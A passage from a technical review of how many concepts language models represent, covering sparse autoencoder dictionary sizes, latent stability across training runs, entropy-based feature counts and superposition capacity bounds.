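where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs and L(n) is the remaining loss on a feature with n latents. If every feature is a single direction that is either present or absent, one latent is enough for each. The best allocation is then one latent for each of the N most common features, which fits the link between frequency and latents in Claude 3 Sonnet.

A feature manifold, such as a circle, can use more. The model assumes that frequencies and losses both follow power laws:

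pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α) and L(n) ∝ n^−β

A larger α means frequency drops faster from common features to rare ones. A smaller β means each additional latent on a manifold keeps reducing the loss a little, so the manifold can take many latents before adding more stops being worthwhile.

At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another brings no gain. The benefit of one more latent, which is proportional to pᵢ × nᵢ^−(1+β), must therefore be the same for every feature. This gives

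nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α) / (1 + β)

If β is smaller than α, γ is greater than 1, and the sum of all these terms is finite however many features there are. Each common feature then takes a fixed fraction of the dictionary. Feature i gets about N × i^−γ latents, up to a constant, and the SAE discovers features only up to the point where this number falls to one. The number discovered, D, therefore grows as

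D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the exponent is 0.8, so ten times as many latents capture about 6.3 times as many features, and a hundred times as many capture about 40 times as many. If β is larger than α, the number of features captured, D, grows in proportion to the number of latents, N.

A single manifold can take up nearly all of an SAE's latents. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, and every other feature needed just one latent. With α = 0.5 and a much smaller β, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

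Michaud and colleagues doubt that real SAEs behave this way but don't rule it out. When they trained SAEs on artificial spheres whose points were all the same distance from the centre, the loss on some of them was still falling at 10,000 latents. For spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05. But when the distance varied, as it would if a concept can be present weakly or strongly, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. Engels and colleagues saw this kind of variation in the clusters for days and months. Working latents also rarely have nearly identical directions, which is further evidence against heavy crowding on low-dimensional manifolds.

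The value of α is uncertain too. On a logarithmic plot of firing frequency against rank, the latents of two Gemma-2 dictionaries had slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which the paper suggests correspond to an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. However, the slope in the formula for pᵢ is −(1 + α), so these slopes would give a negative α. The number of features discovered would then grow in proportion to the size of the SAE. Neither estimate of α is reliable, because splitting and absorption change how often latents fire, and a latent's frequency may differ from that of any real feature. Absorption also violates the model's assumption that each latent is used for a single feature.

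### Five criteria and an ideal number

Zhang and Wang start from what a dictionary would need in order to serve as a list of concepts. They set out five criteria:

1. Non-redundancy: each concept has only one latent.
2. Completeness: every concept has a latent.
3. Monosemanticity: each latent stands for only one concept.
4. No dead units: every latent stands for something.
5. Sparsity: few latents fire on any one input, so that a person can follow an explanation based on them.

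The first four together describe a one-to-one match between latents and concepts, which is possible only if the dictionary has exactly as many latents as concepts. Zhang and Wang call this the ideal number. A smaller dictionary must leave out concepts or put several into one latent, and a larger one must contain dead latents or duplicates.

Enlarging a dictionary until dead latents and duplicates appear is not a reliable way to find the ideal number of latents. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had 65% dead latents, which suggests that it was too big, but it also lacked latents for 40% of London's boroughs, which suggests that it was too small. Both problems can occur at once because training does not distribute latents in the ideal way. The ideal number also depends on how finely one divides concepts.

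The criteria are still useful for checking a dictionary. Zhang and Wang applied them to more than 600 SAEs and separated the latents by dominance, a latent's share of the total firing on an input, averaged over inputs. Activity was very uneven. In SAEs with thousands of latents, the ten that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the total firing, and more than 30% in some SAEs.

The most dominant quarter of latents were slightly harder to interpret. On Zhang and Wang's ranking test, the scorer got the full order right 61.8% of the time for these latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap appeared in 65% of the SAEs. It was largest, at 5 to 6 percentage points, in two designs that keep only the largest firing values, and absent in two others. In a check on artificial data with known concepts and no language model, dominant latents were also less likely to fire within a single concept.

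Redundancy showed a clearer pattern, with duplicates concentrated among the latents that do most of the firing. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many redundant pairs (decoder cosine of at least 0.7) as the average active latent. In SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty, 26% of the ten most dominant latents had a near-duplicate within the dominant quarter. Merging duplicates would therefore change the description of a typical activation more than the length of the list.

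## Estimating the number from activity and from repeated training runs

Some estimates of the number of concepts depend less on dictionary size than a plain count of latents does. Researchers can weight latents by how active they are, count only the latents that reappear when they train the SAE again, or compare dictionaries of several sizes with a quality score. All of these estimate how many concepts a method finds, not how many a model could store or how many are active at one moment.

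### Weighting latents by activity

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add up each latent's firing values over many texts and divide by the total for all latents. This gives the latent's share of activity, p. They then calculate the entropy of the shares and an effective number of features, F:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ and F = e^H

F equals n when n latents have equal shares and is lower when the shares are uneven. For example, four latents with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 × ln 2, so F is 2^1.75, or about 3.4.

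Suppose a larger dictionary replaces the most active of these latents with two synonyms, each with a share of 1/4. The entropy rises to 2.25 × ln 2 and F to about 4.8, although there is no new concept. In general, splitting a latent with share p into equal halves multiplies F by 2^p, so the estimate can change a lot when a very active latent is split but barely changes when a rare one is.

Ecologists use the same formula to measure the diversity of species. It belongs to a family of measures called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare species:

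D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

With q = 0, every latent that fires counts fully, so the count for the four latents in the example is 4. As q approaches 1, the count approaches the entropy count of 3.4, and with q = 2 it is 2.9. The choice of q can change the count much more for a real dictionary, where a few latents fire constantly and thousands fire rarely.

F is better understood as a measure of how widely activity is spread over the dictionary than as a count of neurons. Bereska and colleagues interpret it as the number of neurons a layer would need to carry its features without interference. But if the four features in the example can occur in any combination, they need four dimensions to avoid interference, and F is only 3.4.

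To validate the measure, they trained 100 toy networks that compress 20 features into five neurons, varying how sparse the features were. They calculated reference values from each network's weights, then trained SAEs with 40 latents and calculated the measure again from the latents' activity. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94. So the measure can rank toy networks by how many features they represent, but the correlation doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since doubling every estimate would give the same correlation.

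They also tested whether F keeps growing with the dictionary, using a small network that had learned three tasks, each to determine whether four bits contain an odd number of ones. As the dictionary grew to 16 times the width of the layer, F levelled off when the sparsity penalty was 0.1 or more but kept rising when it was 0.01. The estimate can therefore still depend on the penalty, which the researcher also chooses, even when it no longer depends on the dictionary size.

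Bereska and colleagues applied existing SAEs with 32,768 latents each to the language model Pythia-70M. In one of the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, about 21,000 latents fired and F was 5,600. Elsewhere, the paper gives F for this layer as 10,000. Both values of F are far above the layer's 512 dimensions.

Comparisons between networks measured in the same way are more informative. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, lowered F by up to 50%. In a network learning to add numbers modulo 53, F fell sharply when the network began to solve problems it had not seen in training. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F for such comparisons and not as a literal count.

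### Training the SAE again

If a latent reflects something in the model, it should reappear when researchers train another SAE from a different random seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* scores each latent by how often it reappears. The researchers trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. They chose one SAE as the anchor and counted, for each of its latents, how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. A latent with a match in 57 of them has a reappearance probability of 0.6.

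They called a latent stable if this probability was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. Most of the SAEs they compared keep only the k largest firing values for each token:

| Type of SAE | Latents firing per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the k largest | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Keeps the k largest | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
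| Keeps the k largest | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| Standard sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |

For the same model, layer and dictionary size, the number of stable latents therefore ranges from about 8,200 to 13,300. The SAE with the most stable latents reconstructs the activations least accurately, so a higher number is not clearly a better estimate.

Removing stable latents damages the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. This held even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their firing less often. The two kinds also respond to different things. Descriptions of unstable latents used the word "substring" 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. A typical unstable latent responded to words starting with "Tro", while a typical stable one responded to the phrase "no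 longer".

The subspace that the unstable latents span together reappears across runs, even though their individual directions rarely do. The main directions of variation among the unstable latents in one run described the unstable latents in another run almost as well as that run's own main directions did. So the unstable latents are not just noise, and each run seems to divide the same region of activation space differently. Counting only the stable latents could therefore miss real features in that region, but the number of unstable latents doesn't show how many it contains.

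A control experiment supports using stability as a filter. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, but many still got descriptions that predicted their firing well. Checking stability can therefore catch a meaningless dictionary that checking descriptions alone would miss. However, a stable latent may still stand for more than one concept, because every run may merge two concepts that always occur together.

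### How settings and neighbours affect stability

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much steeper decline in stability at high k. They trained three SAEs with 8,192 latents for each value of k on Pythia-70M, and counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. After a billion tokens of training, 64.2% of latents were stable at k = 64 and 55.7% at k = 128, but only 3.4% at k = 256. The number of stable latents in the same layer of the same model therefore fell from about 5,300 at k = 64 to about 280 at k = 256.

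Many latents at k = 256 never fired, and even among those that did, only about 16% were stable. The layer has 512 dimensions, so letting 256 latents fire at once probably leaves many equally good ways to reconstruct an activation. The data would then determine few of the directions an SAE learns.

Requiring a match in only two other runs is also a looser test than the one with 95 runs. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.8 has a 64% chance of passing the two-run test. In both studies, every run used the training data in the same order, which makes the dictionaries easier to match and probably inflates the share of latents counted as stable.

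The amount of training also matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a strict one-to-one match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was only slightly worse than the reference even at 5 million tokens, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its list of directions is stable. More training doesn't remove all the disagreement. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

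Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues looked for signs in a single run that a latent is stable. The best single sign was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In 81.6% of random pairs of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable latent was more crowded. Firing frequency identified the stable latent in only 61.0% of pairs, and a classifier that combined crowding, frequency and four other statistics did so in 86.9%.

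They had expected the opposite, because a latent in a crowded region seems easier to replace with a slightly different direction. A crowded region might just make it easier to find some match above 0.7. To test this, they rotated the other dictionary at random, which keeps its internal arrangement but destroys any real correspondence. Crowding then predicted the closest matches no better than chance. Matches between the unrotated dictionaries also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-closest latent in the other dictionary had a correlation of at most 0.03, so the matches seem genuine, at least in what the latents respond to.

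If stable latents tend to have close neighbours, some of them may be parts of one split concept or points on one manifold. Exact duplicates were rare in these dictionaries, but anyone counting stable latents would still have to decide which moderately similar ones to group together.

Researchers can also look for repetition across models instead of seeds. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary for four language models and measured how many models use each latent:

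N = (Σ nₘ)² / Σ nₘ²

Here nₘ is the number of tokens on which model m activates the latent. If all four models activate it equally often, N is 4. If one model activates it on 300 tokens, another on 100, and the other two on none, N is 1.6. All four models used most of the latents about equally. This equal use is weaker evidence than a match between independent runs, because the training was designed to push the models to use the same latents.

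### Estimating how many directions are still missing

After several runs, a researcher might ask how many new directions another run would add. Ecologists ask a similar question about species they have not yet caught. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) describes how the naturalist Corbet trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times, and so on. A formula by Good and Toulmin predicts how many new species another two years would bring by alternately adding and subtracting these numbers: 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75.

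A training run differs from a trapped butterfly because it produces thousands of directions at once. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, study an estimator for samples that each contain many features. After n samples, it predicts that the next one will contain

K₁ / n

new features, where K₁ is the number of features seen in exactly one sample so far. If 400 directions have appeared in only one of five runs, a sixth run should add about 80.

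If a sixth run were added, a direction that appeared in exactly one of the six runs would be equally likely to have appeared in any of them, so about a sixth of such directions would be new in the sixth run. K₁ / n approximates the number of new directions using only the existing runs.

No published study appears to apply this estimator to SAEs, although the GPT-2 experiments produced the necessary data. The researchers pooled the latents from up to 96 runs, leaving out any that had a cosine of at least 0.7 with one already in the pool. They used the pool to build a more stable dictionary, not to estimate how many directions were missing.

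The estimator would fit SAEs poorly because it assumes that features appear independently, but a dictionary has a fixed number of latents, so learning one feature can leave no room for another. Unstable subspaces are a bigger problem, because if each run divides the same subspace differently, new runs can keep adding directions without finding any new concept. The estimate could also be too low, because a concept too rare to get a latent at the dictionary size used will be missing from every run.

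### Choosing the number with a score

Another approach is to train dictionaries of several sizes and choose the one that scores best. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, 2026) did this to sort the steps in language models' written reasoning, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They averaged the activations within each sentence and trained very small SAEs, with 5 to 50 latents in steps of five, on six layers of each of nine models. Each latent stood for one category of reasoning step, and a language model wrote its title and description.

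They then averaged three scores, all based on a language model's judgements:

- Consistency is how accurately the language model can tell from a category's description which sentences belong to it.
- Completeness is how confident the language model is when it classifies sentences into their assigned categories.
- Independence is the share of category pairs that the language model rates as less than 0.5 similar.

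The combined score tended to rise with the number of categories, but the gains shrank at around 10 to 20, or earlier for some models. The researchers chose dictionaries of 5 to 15 latents. The score has no clear peak, so the choice depends on when a further gain seems too small to matter. The researchers also rescaled the scores within each model so that the worst configuration got 0 and the best got 1, which can make a small difference look large.

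The categories were reproducible. When Venhoff and colleagues trained an SAE with 15 latents from five different seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 latents (93.3%) had a match in another run. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that only about 30% of latents matched between runs of a large SAE. But dictionaries of 10 or 20 latents might be just as stable, so the match rate doesn't show that 15 is the right number.

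For ordinary SAEs, there may be no elbow. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between the number of active latents and reconstruction accuracy. The researchers took the lack of an elbow as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts.

A score is also useful for choosing a number only if bad dictionaries score poorly on it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with either the decoder directions or the encoder weights fixed at random values, or with the directions allowed to move only slightly from a random start. These restricted SAEs scored up to 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and were about as good for editing facts in the model. It would therefore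 be hard to use common scores to tell a dictionary with the right directions from one with largely random ones.

### Tests in which the true number is known

Researchers can check an estimate directly if they generate artificial activations from a known list of features. Korznikov and colleagues chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents, set to use about 20 at a time. Each SAE therefore had the correct size and sparsity, which researchers could not ensure with a real model.

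When all features were equally common, an SAE that keeps the k largest values for each token recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none. One found 3 of the 3,200 features, although its reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the best SAE recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. All four explained about 71% of the variance.

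The entropy count can be far from the true number, as the same data show. In the version with rare features, feature frequencies range from about 1 in 16 activations to 1 in 316,000. Even a perfect dictionary, with one latent for each of the 3,200 features, would have an F of only about 880, because the rare features contribute little activity. When all features are equally common, a perfect dictionary would have an F of 3,200.

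Counting stable latents can also miss real features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* includes a test with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lie in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. A count of stable latents would therefore come to about 80 instead of 100.

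*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a more realistic test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of the features form hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only with its more general parent. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

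The test's uniqueness measure is directly relevant to counting. It matches each latent to the closest planted feature, then divides the number of different features matched by the number of latents. If four latents match features A, A, B and C, uniqueness is 0.75 and the dictionary covers three features. But every latent has a closest feature, even if the match is poor, so the test also measures how well each latent's firing predicts its feature.

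On that measure, the best SAEs reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear classifiers that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on the correct labels reached 0.97 for the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained enough information to do better. The SAEs with the most accurate reconstructions were among the worst at identifying features. These SAEs choose their latents one after another and could use chance overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction without finding the underlying features.

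These artificial features are all straight lines, which SAEs are designed for, so curved concepts can't have caused the errors in this test. Real activations may cause further errors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to choose the number of features, how strongly they are correlated and how deep the hierarchies go, because nobody knows the right values for a language model.

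## How many concepts a model could store

Researchers estimate how many concepts a model could store by assuming that features are directions and calculating how many fit into a layer with d dimensions before interference makes them unreadable. The answer depends heavily on how many features are active at once and whether occasional errors are acceptable.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

Far more than d directions fit into d dimensions if they may overlap slightly. Suppose we draw m directions at random. For any one pair, the probability that the cosine is above μ or below −μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs outside these limits is at most m² × e^(−dμ²/2). If that is less than 1, at least one possible draw has no such pair. This holds as long as

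m < e^(dμ²/4)

With 4,096 dimensions and a limit of 0.1, the formula gives about 28,000 directions. Because the number of dimensions, d, is in the exponent, doubling it squares the number of directions, to about 780 million. Doubling the limit to 0.2 with 4,096 dimensions gives about 6 × 10¹⁷.

These figures concern pairs of directions, but an activation is a sum of several. If 20 features are active at strength 1, and each overlaps with an absent feature by 0.1 with the same sign, the absent feature's reading is 2, twice what a single feature present at strength 1 would give on its own.

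Different sums can also be identical, as in the pentagon example, and no decoder can then tell them apart.

### Storing a feature and reading it

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, as described at the start. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's value, with an error below ε. The next layer begins by taking dot products, so it can use an accessible feature immediately.

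A feature can be represented linearly without being accessible linearly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives an example with two on-or-off features on a single axis, one adding 1 and the other subtracting 1. Suppose each is on 1% of the time, independently of the other. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both are on and cancel out. It explains about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder explains only 50%, no matter how rare the features are.

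A feature's probe vector can differ from its direction. If "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), their cosine is 0.6. But the probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1.25) does the reverse, so neither feature interferes with the other's reading. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove that this can work on a large scale, even if all feature directions are almost parallel. This requires vectors with length greater than one, because if all the vectors have length one and the error is very small, the directions must be nearly perpendicular. Since interference depends on the probes too, the cosine between two latents' decoder directions is an unreliable guide to how much the features interfere.

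### Reading every combination

Suppose there are m features with values between −1 and 1, and at most k are active at once. If linear probes must read every feature to within ε for every possible combination, the number of dimensions needed is at least of order

(k² / log k) × log(m/k)

and a number of order k² × log m is enough. Both expressions leave out a constant that depends on ε, and the lower bound applies when k is small compared with m. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the number active at once can grow only roughly with its square root.

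The proof that k² × log m is enough uses random directions:

1. Draw m random directions and use each one as its own probe.
2. With enough dimensions, no two directions overlap by more than ε/k.
3. The k active features then add at most k × ε/k = ε to any reading.

Substituting ε/k for ε in the earlier formula for random directions gives a requirement of about 4(k/ε)² × ln m dimensions. The error must stay below 0.5 to tell 0 from 1. At that limit, with a million features in total, four active features require about 3,500 dimensions. Doubling k quadruples the requirement, so eight active features require about 14,100.

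The proof of the lower bound shows that with too few dimensions, some combination must cause a large error:

1. Make a table of the dot products between every probe and every feature direction. The entries on the diagonal, where a probe meets its own feature, are close to 1. Because all the vectors have d dimensions, the table's rank is at most d, meaning that every row is a combination of at most d rows.
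2. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every group of about m/(4k) features must therefore contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
3. Draw a link between the features in each such pair. By Turán's theorem, a network in which every group of this size contains a link must have many links overall. At least one probe must then respond to 2k or more other features by more than ε/k.
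4. At least k of those responses have the same sign. If exactly these k features are active, their contributions add up to an error greater than ε.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove a similar lower bound for on-or-off features when each probe also adds an offset and replaces negative results with zero. A standard SAE encoder has this form, so the bound applies to it.

Random directions guarantee four active features in about 3,500 dimensions, but better arrangements can allow more. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calculates the exact limit for on-or-off features when all pairs of directions have the same absolute cosine, which is the most even spread possible. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the limit would be 32 active features, if such an arrangement exists. Each overlap would be about 1/64. An absent feature could receive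 up to 32 positive overlaps and a present one up to 31 negative overlaps, and the cut-off between absent and present has to leave room for both. Even with this arrangement, the limit on active features grows only with the square root of the number of dimensions.

### A decoder that searches

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, needs far fewer dimensions. A classical result is that on the order of k × log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover any combination of up to k of the m features exactly. Of all the sets of feature values that would produce the activation, the decoder picks the one with the smallest total magnitude. This search is non-linear and requires knowing the feature directions, so a single layer can't do it with one round of dot products.

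Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, suggests that a language model could do something similar over several layers, and so use features packed too densely for an SAE's one-step encoder to separate. In tests on Qwen3-4B with 32 latents active per token, replacing the activations with an SAE's reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100 for a one-step encoder and 0.041 for one that picks latents one after another. Another multi-step encoder did no better than the one-step encoder in most settings. These results are weak evidence about how the model reads features, since SAEs that pick latents one after another can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features.

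### Allowing rare failures

The k² in the linear bounds comes from the worst case, in which all the overlaps shift a reading in the same direction. Usually the overlaps have mixed signs and partly cancel. The sum of k random overlaps is typically about √(k/d), so keeping it below a fixed level requires the number of dimensions, d, to grow in proportion to k.

Vompa proves this for random directions and any set of k active features chosen in advance. Without other noise, all readings are within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

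d ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ)

For a million features, an error limit of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, 4,096 dimensions are enough for 26 active features. The worst-case proof with random directions guarantees only four.

The table shows how each requirement changes, starting from a million features with eight active:

| Requirement | Order of dimensions | Effect of doubling k | Effect of doubling m |
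|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, every combination: needed | (k² / log k) × log(m/k) | × 2.8 | × 1.06 |
| Linear, every combination: enough | k² × log m | × 4 | × 1.05 |
| Linear, rare failures: enough | k × log m | × 2 | × 1.05 |
| Search, every combination: enough | k × log(m/k) | × 1.9 | × 1.06 |

In simulations with up to 4,096 features in 64 to 512 dimensions, failure rates approached Vompa's predictions as failures became rarer. Ivanitskiy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for well-spread directions when features switch on independently. In that case, on the order of d / log m features can be active, instead of √d.

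Both results assume a kind of randomness that real features lack. The overlap between "Christmas" and "December", for instance, does not average out. This overlap helps when the two occur together, as in the earlier word experiment, but Vompa notes that a model may also need to represent "Christmas in July". Failures that are rare overall could be common for unusual combinations like this.

The requirement also depends on what counts as failure. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a layer that must report, for every pair of features, whether both are active. When k is very small compared with m, the requirement ranges from 2 to 16 times k × log m. The multiplier is 2 if it is enough that the outputs are probably all correct, and 16 if the expected number of errors must approach zero and the cut-off is fixed halfway between one and two active features. The two error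 criteria differ because one unlucky input can produce many errors at once.

Computing new features can be much harder than storing them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a result by Adler and Shavit about networks whose weights can be set to compute any chosen list of pairwise combinations, such as "legal and formal". If the network has a fixed number of layers and limited precision, the list can have at most on the order of d² / log d entries, because the network has only about d² weights and they must specify the whole list. A network built for one particular list may need fewer weights.

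### Estimating capacity from token embeddings

Applying a packing formula to a real model requires knowing how much overlap the model tolerates. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates this from the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. It sets the tolerated overlap at the mean cosine between all pairs of embeddings plus two standard deviations. Pairs above this level are supposed to be related in meaning or spelling, such as "cat" and "cats".

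For Llama 2 7B, with 4,096 dimensions, the tolerated overlap is 0.0645. A formula fitted to random directions then allows only 277 directions, although the model has 32,000 tokens. Guha concludes that training packs directions much more tightly than chance. To estimate how tightly, Guha used an optimizer to spread 2,000 to 32,000 vectors as far apart as possible in up to 4,096 dimensions, and fitted a new formula to the results:

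m ≤ d × e^(dε²/C), with C ≈ 1.293

A version with three more fitted constants gives the capacities in the table.

| Model | Dimensions | Tolerated overlap | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.0550 | 457,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.0554 | 6.4 million |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.0645 | 40 million |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7,168 | 0.0592 | 1.2 billion |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.0441 | 44 million |
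| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.0996 | 8 quadrillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.0481 | 122 billion |

The two 70B models have the same number of dimensions, but their estimates differ by a factor of almost 200 million because their tolerated overlaps differ by 0.056. The estimate also depends on the formula. For Llama 2 7B, the simpler version gives about 2 billion instead of 40 million, although both versions fit the experiments well. Those experiments had at most 32,000 vectors, so both figures extrapolate far beyond the data.

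The measurement also doesn't match the formula, which limits the largest overlap. The measured value is the mean plus two standard deviations, and some pairs of embeddings exceed it (about 2% if the cosines follow a normal distribution). For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, this threshold is about 0.03 whether there are a thousand directions or a billion, so it may be of little use for estimating how many would fit. The gap between 277 and 32,000 is therefore not good evidence that training packs directions tightly.

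Guha acknowledges that the threshold is a rule of thumb and that features inside the network may tolerate a different amount of overlap than embeddings do. The method gives no usable estimate for many smaller models, including Gemma-2-2B, the source of many of the dictionaries described earlier, because their threshold is above 0.2. Most of these smaller models use the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them, which may explain the high overlap.

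The estimate also doesn't account for how many features are active at once. With overlaps of 0.0645, eight active features could in the worst case shift another feature's reading by 0.52, which is enough to make it unclear whether that feature is present.

### Features that a network leaves out

A model may not learn to store a feature even when it has room for it. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied when this happens in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, using a larger version of the toy network by Elhage and colleagues. In one experiment, they used 10,000 features of equal importance and frequency, with an average of 50 active at once, and varied the number of dimensions.

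In narrow networks, some features had directions of similar, substantial length, while the rest had lengths close to zero, so the network had effectively dropped them. As the number of dimensions grew, the network represented more features, and at a critical width it represented all of them. Even below that width, it represented more features than it had dimensions.

The split arises because the network balances two costs. Leaving a feature out causes a fixed error whenever the feature is active. Representing it causes interference, which shrinks as the network gets wider. The two costs become comparable at a width of order

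E × log(n/E)

where n is the number of features and E the average number active. For 10,000 features, doubling E from 50 to 100 raises this by a factor of about 1.7. The formula has the same form as the one for compressed sensing, although this network decodes in one step. It can do so because training minimizes the average error and therefore tolerates rare failures.

Below the critical width, the average error barely depends on the number of dimensions, but well above it, the error is inversely proportional to that number. When some features were more frequent than others, the critical width was larger and the network represented the rarest features last. The theory assumes that features are straight directions, and most experiments used independent features whose frequencies differed only moderately.

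If language models behave similarly, an SAE may lack a latent for a rare concept because the model never gave that concept a direction. The SAE may also have been too small to include the concept, as with some of the London boroughs that Claude 3 Sonnet could list.

### From a ceiling to a count

None of these bounds shows how many features a trained model uses. An untrained model with 4,096 dimensions has room for as many directions as a trained one, although it has learned no concepts. Guha similarly notes that the embedding-based estimates describe what is geometrically possible, not what the model has learned.

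Even if a model used all its capacity, the bounds would be hard to turn into a count, because they change greatly with small changes in k. In 4,096 dimensions, with an error limit of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula guarantees room for about 660 million features if 20 are active, 3.9 million if 25 are, and 130,000 if 30 are. Measurements of k are far too imprecise to give a reliable count. For instance, the median of about 25 active J-lens vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 depends on the choice of baseline and covers only one kind of direction.

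A model does not necessarily use every feature that is readable from its activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a proof that suitable random one-layer networks make every pairwise combination of their input features readable, although nobody trained them to compute any. The next layer also has a limited number of neurons, each of which takes only one dot product with the activation, so it can't read an exponential number of features separately, even if all of them are readable.

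Guo and colleagues suggest a more indirect way to count features. In their toy network, the number of features and the number active at once determine how the error changes with width. Researchers might therefore be able to infer the number of features in natural language from the errors of real models of different widths. That would require evidence that real models go through the same transition, which Guo and colleagues have not yet tested with SAEs.
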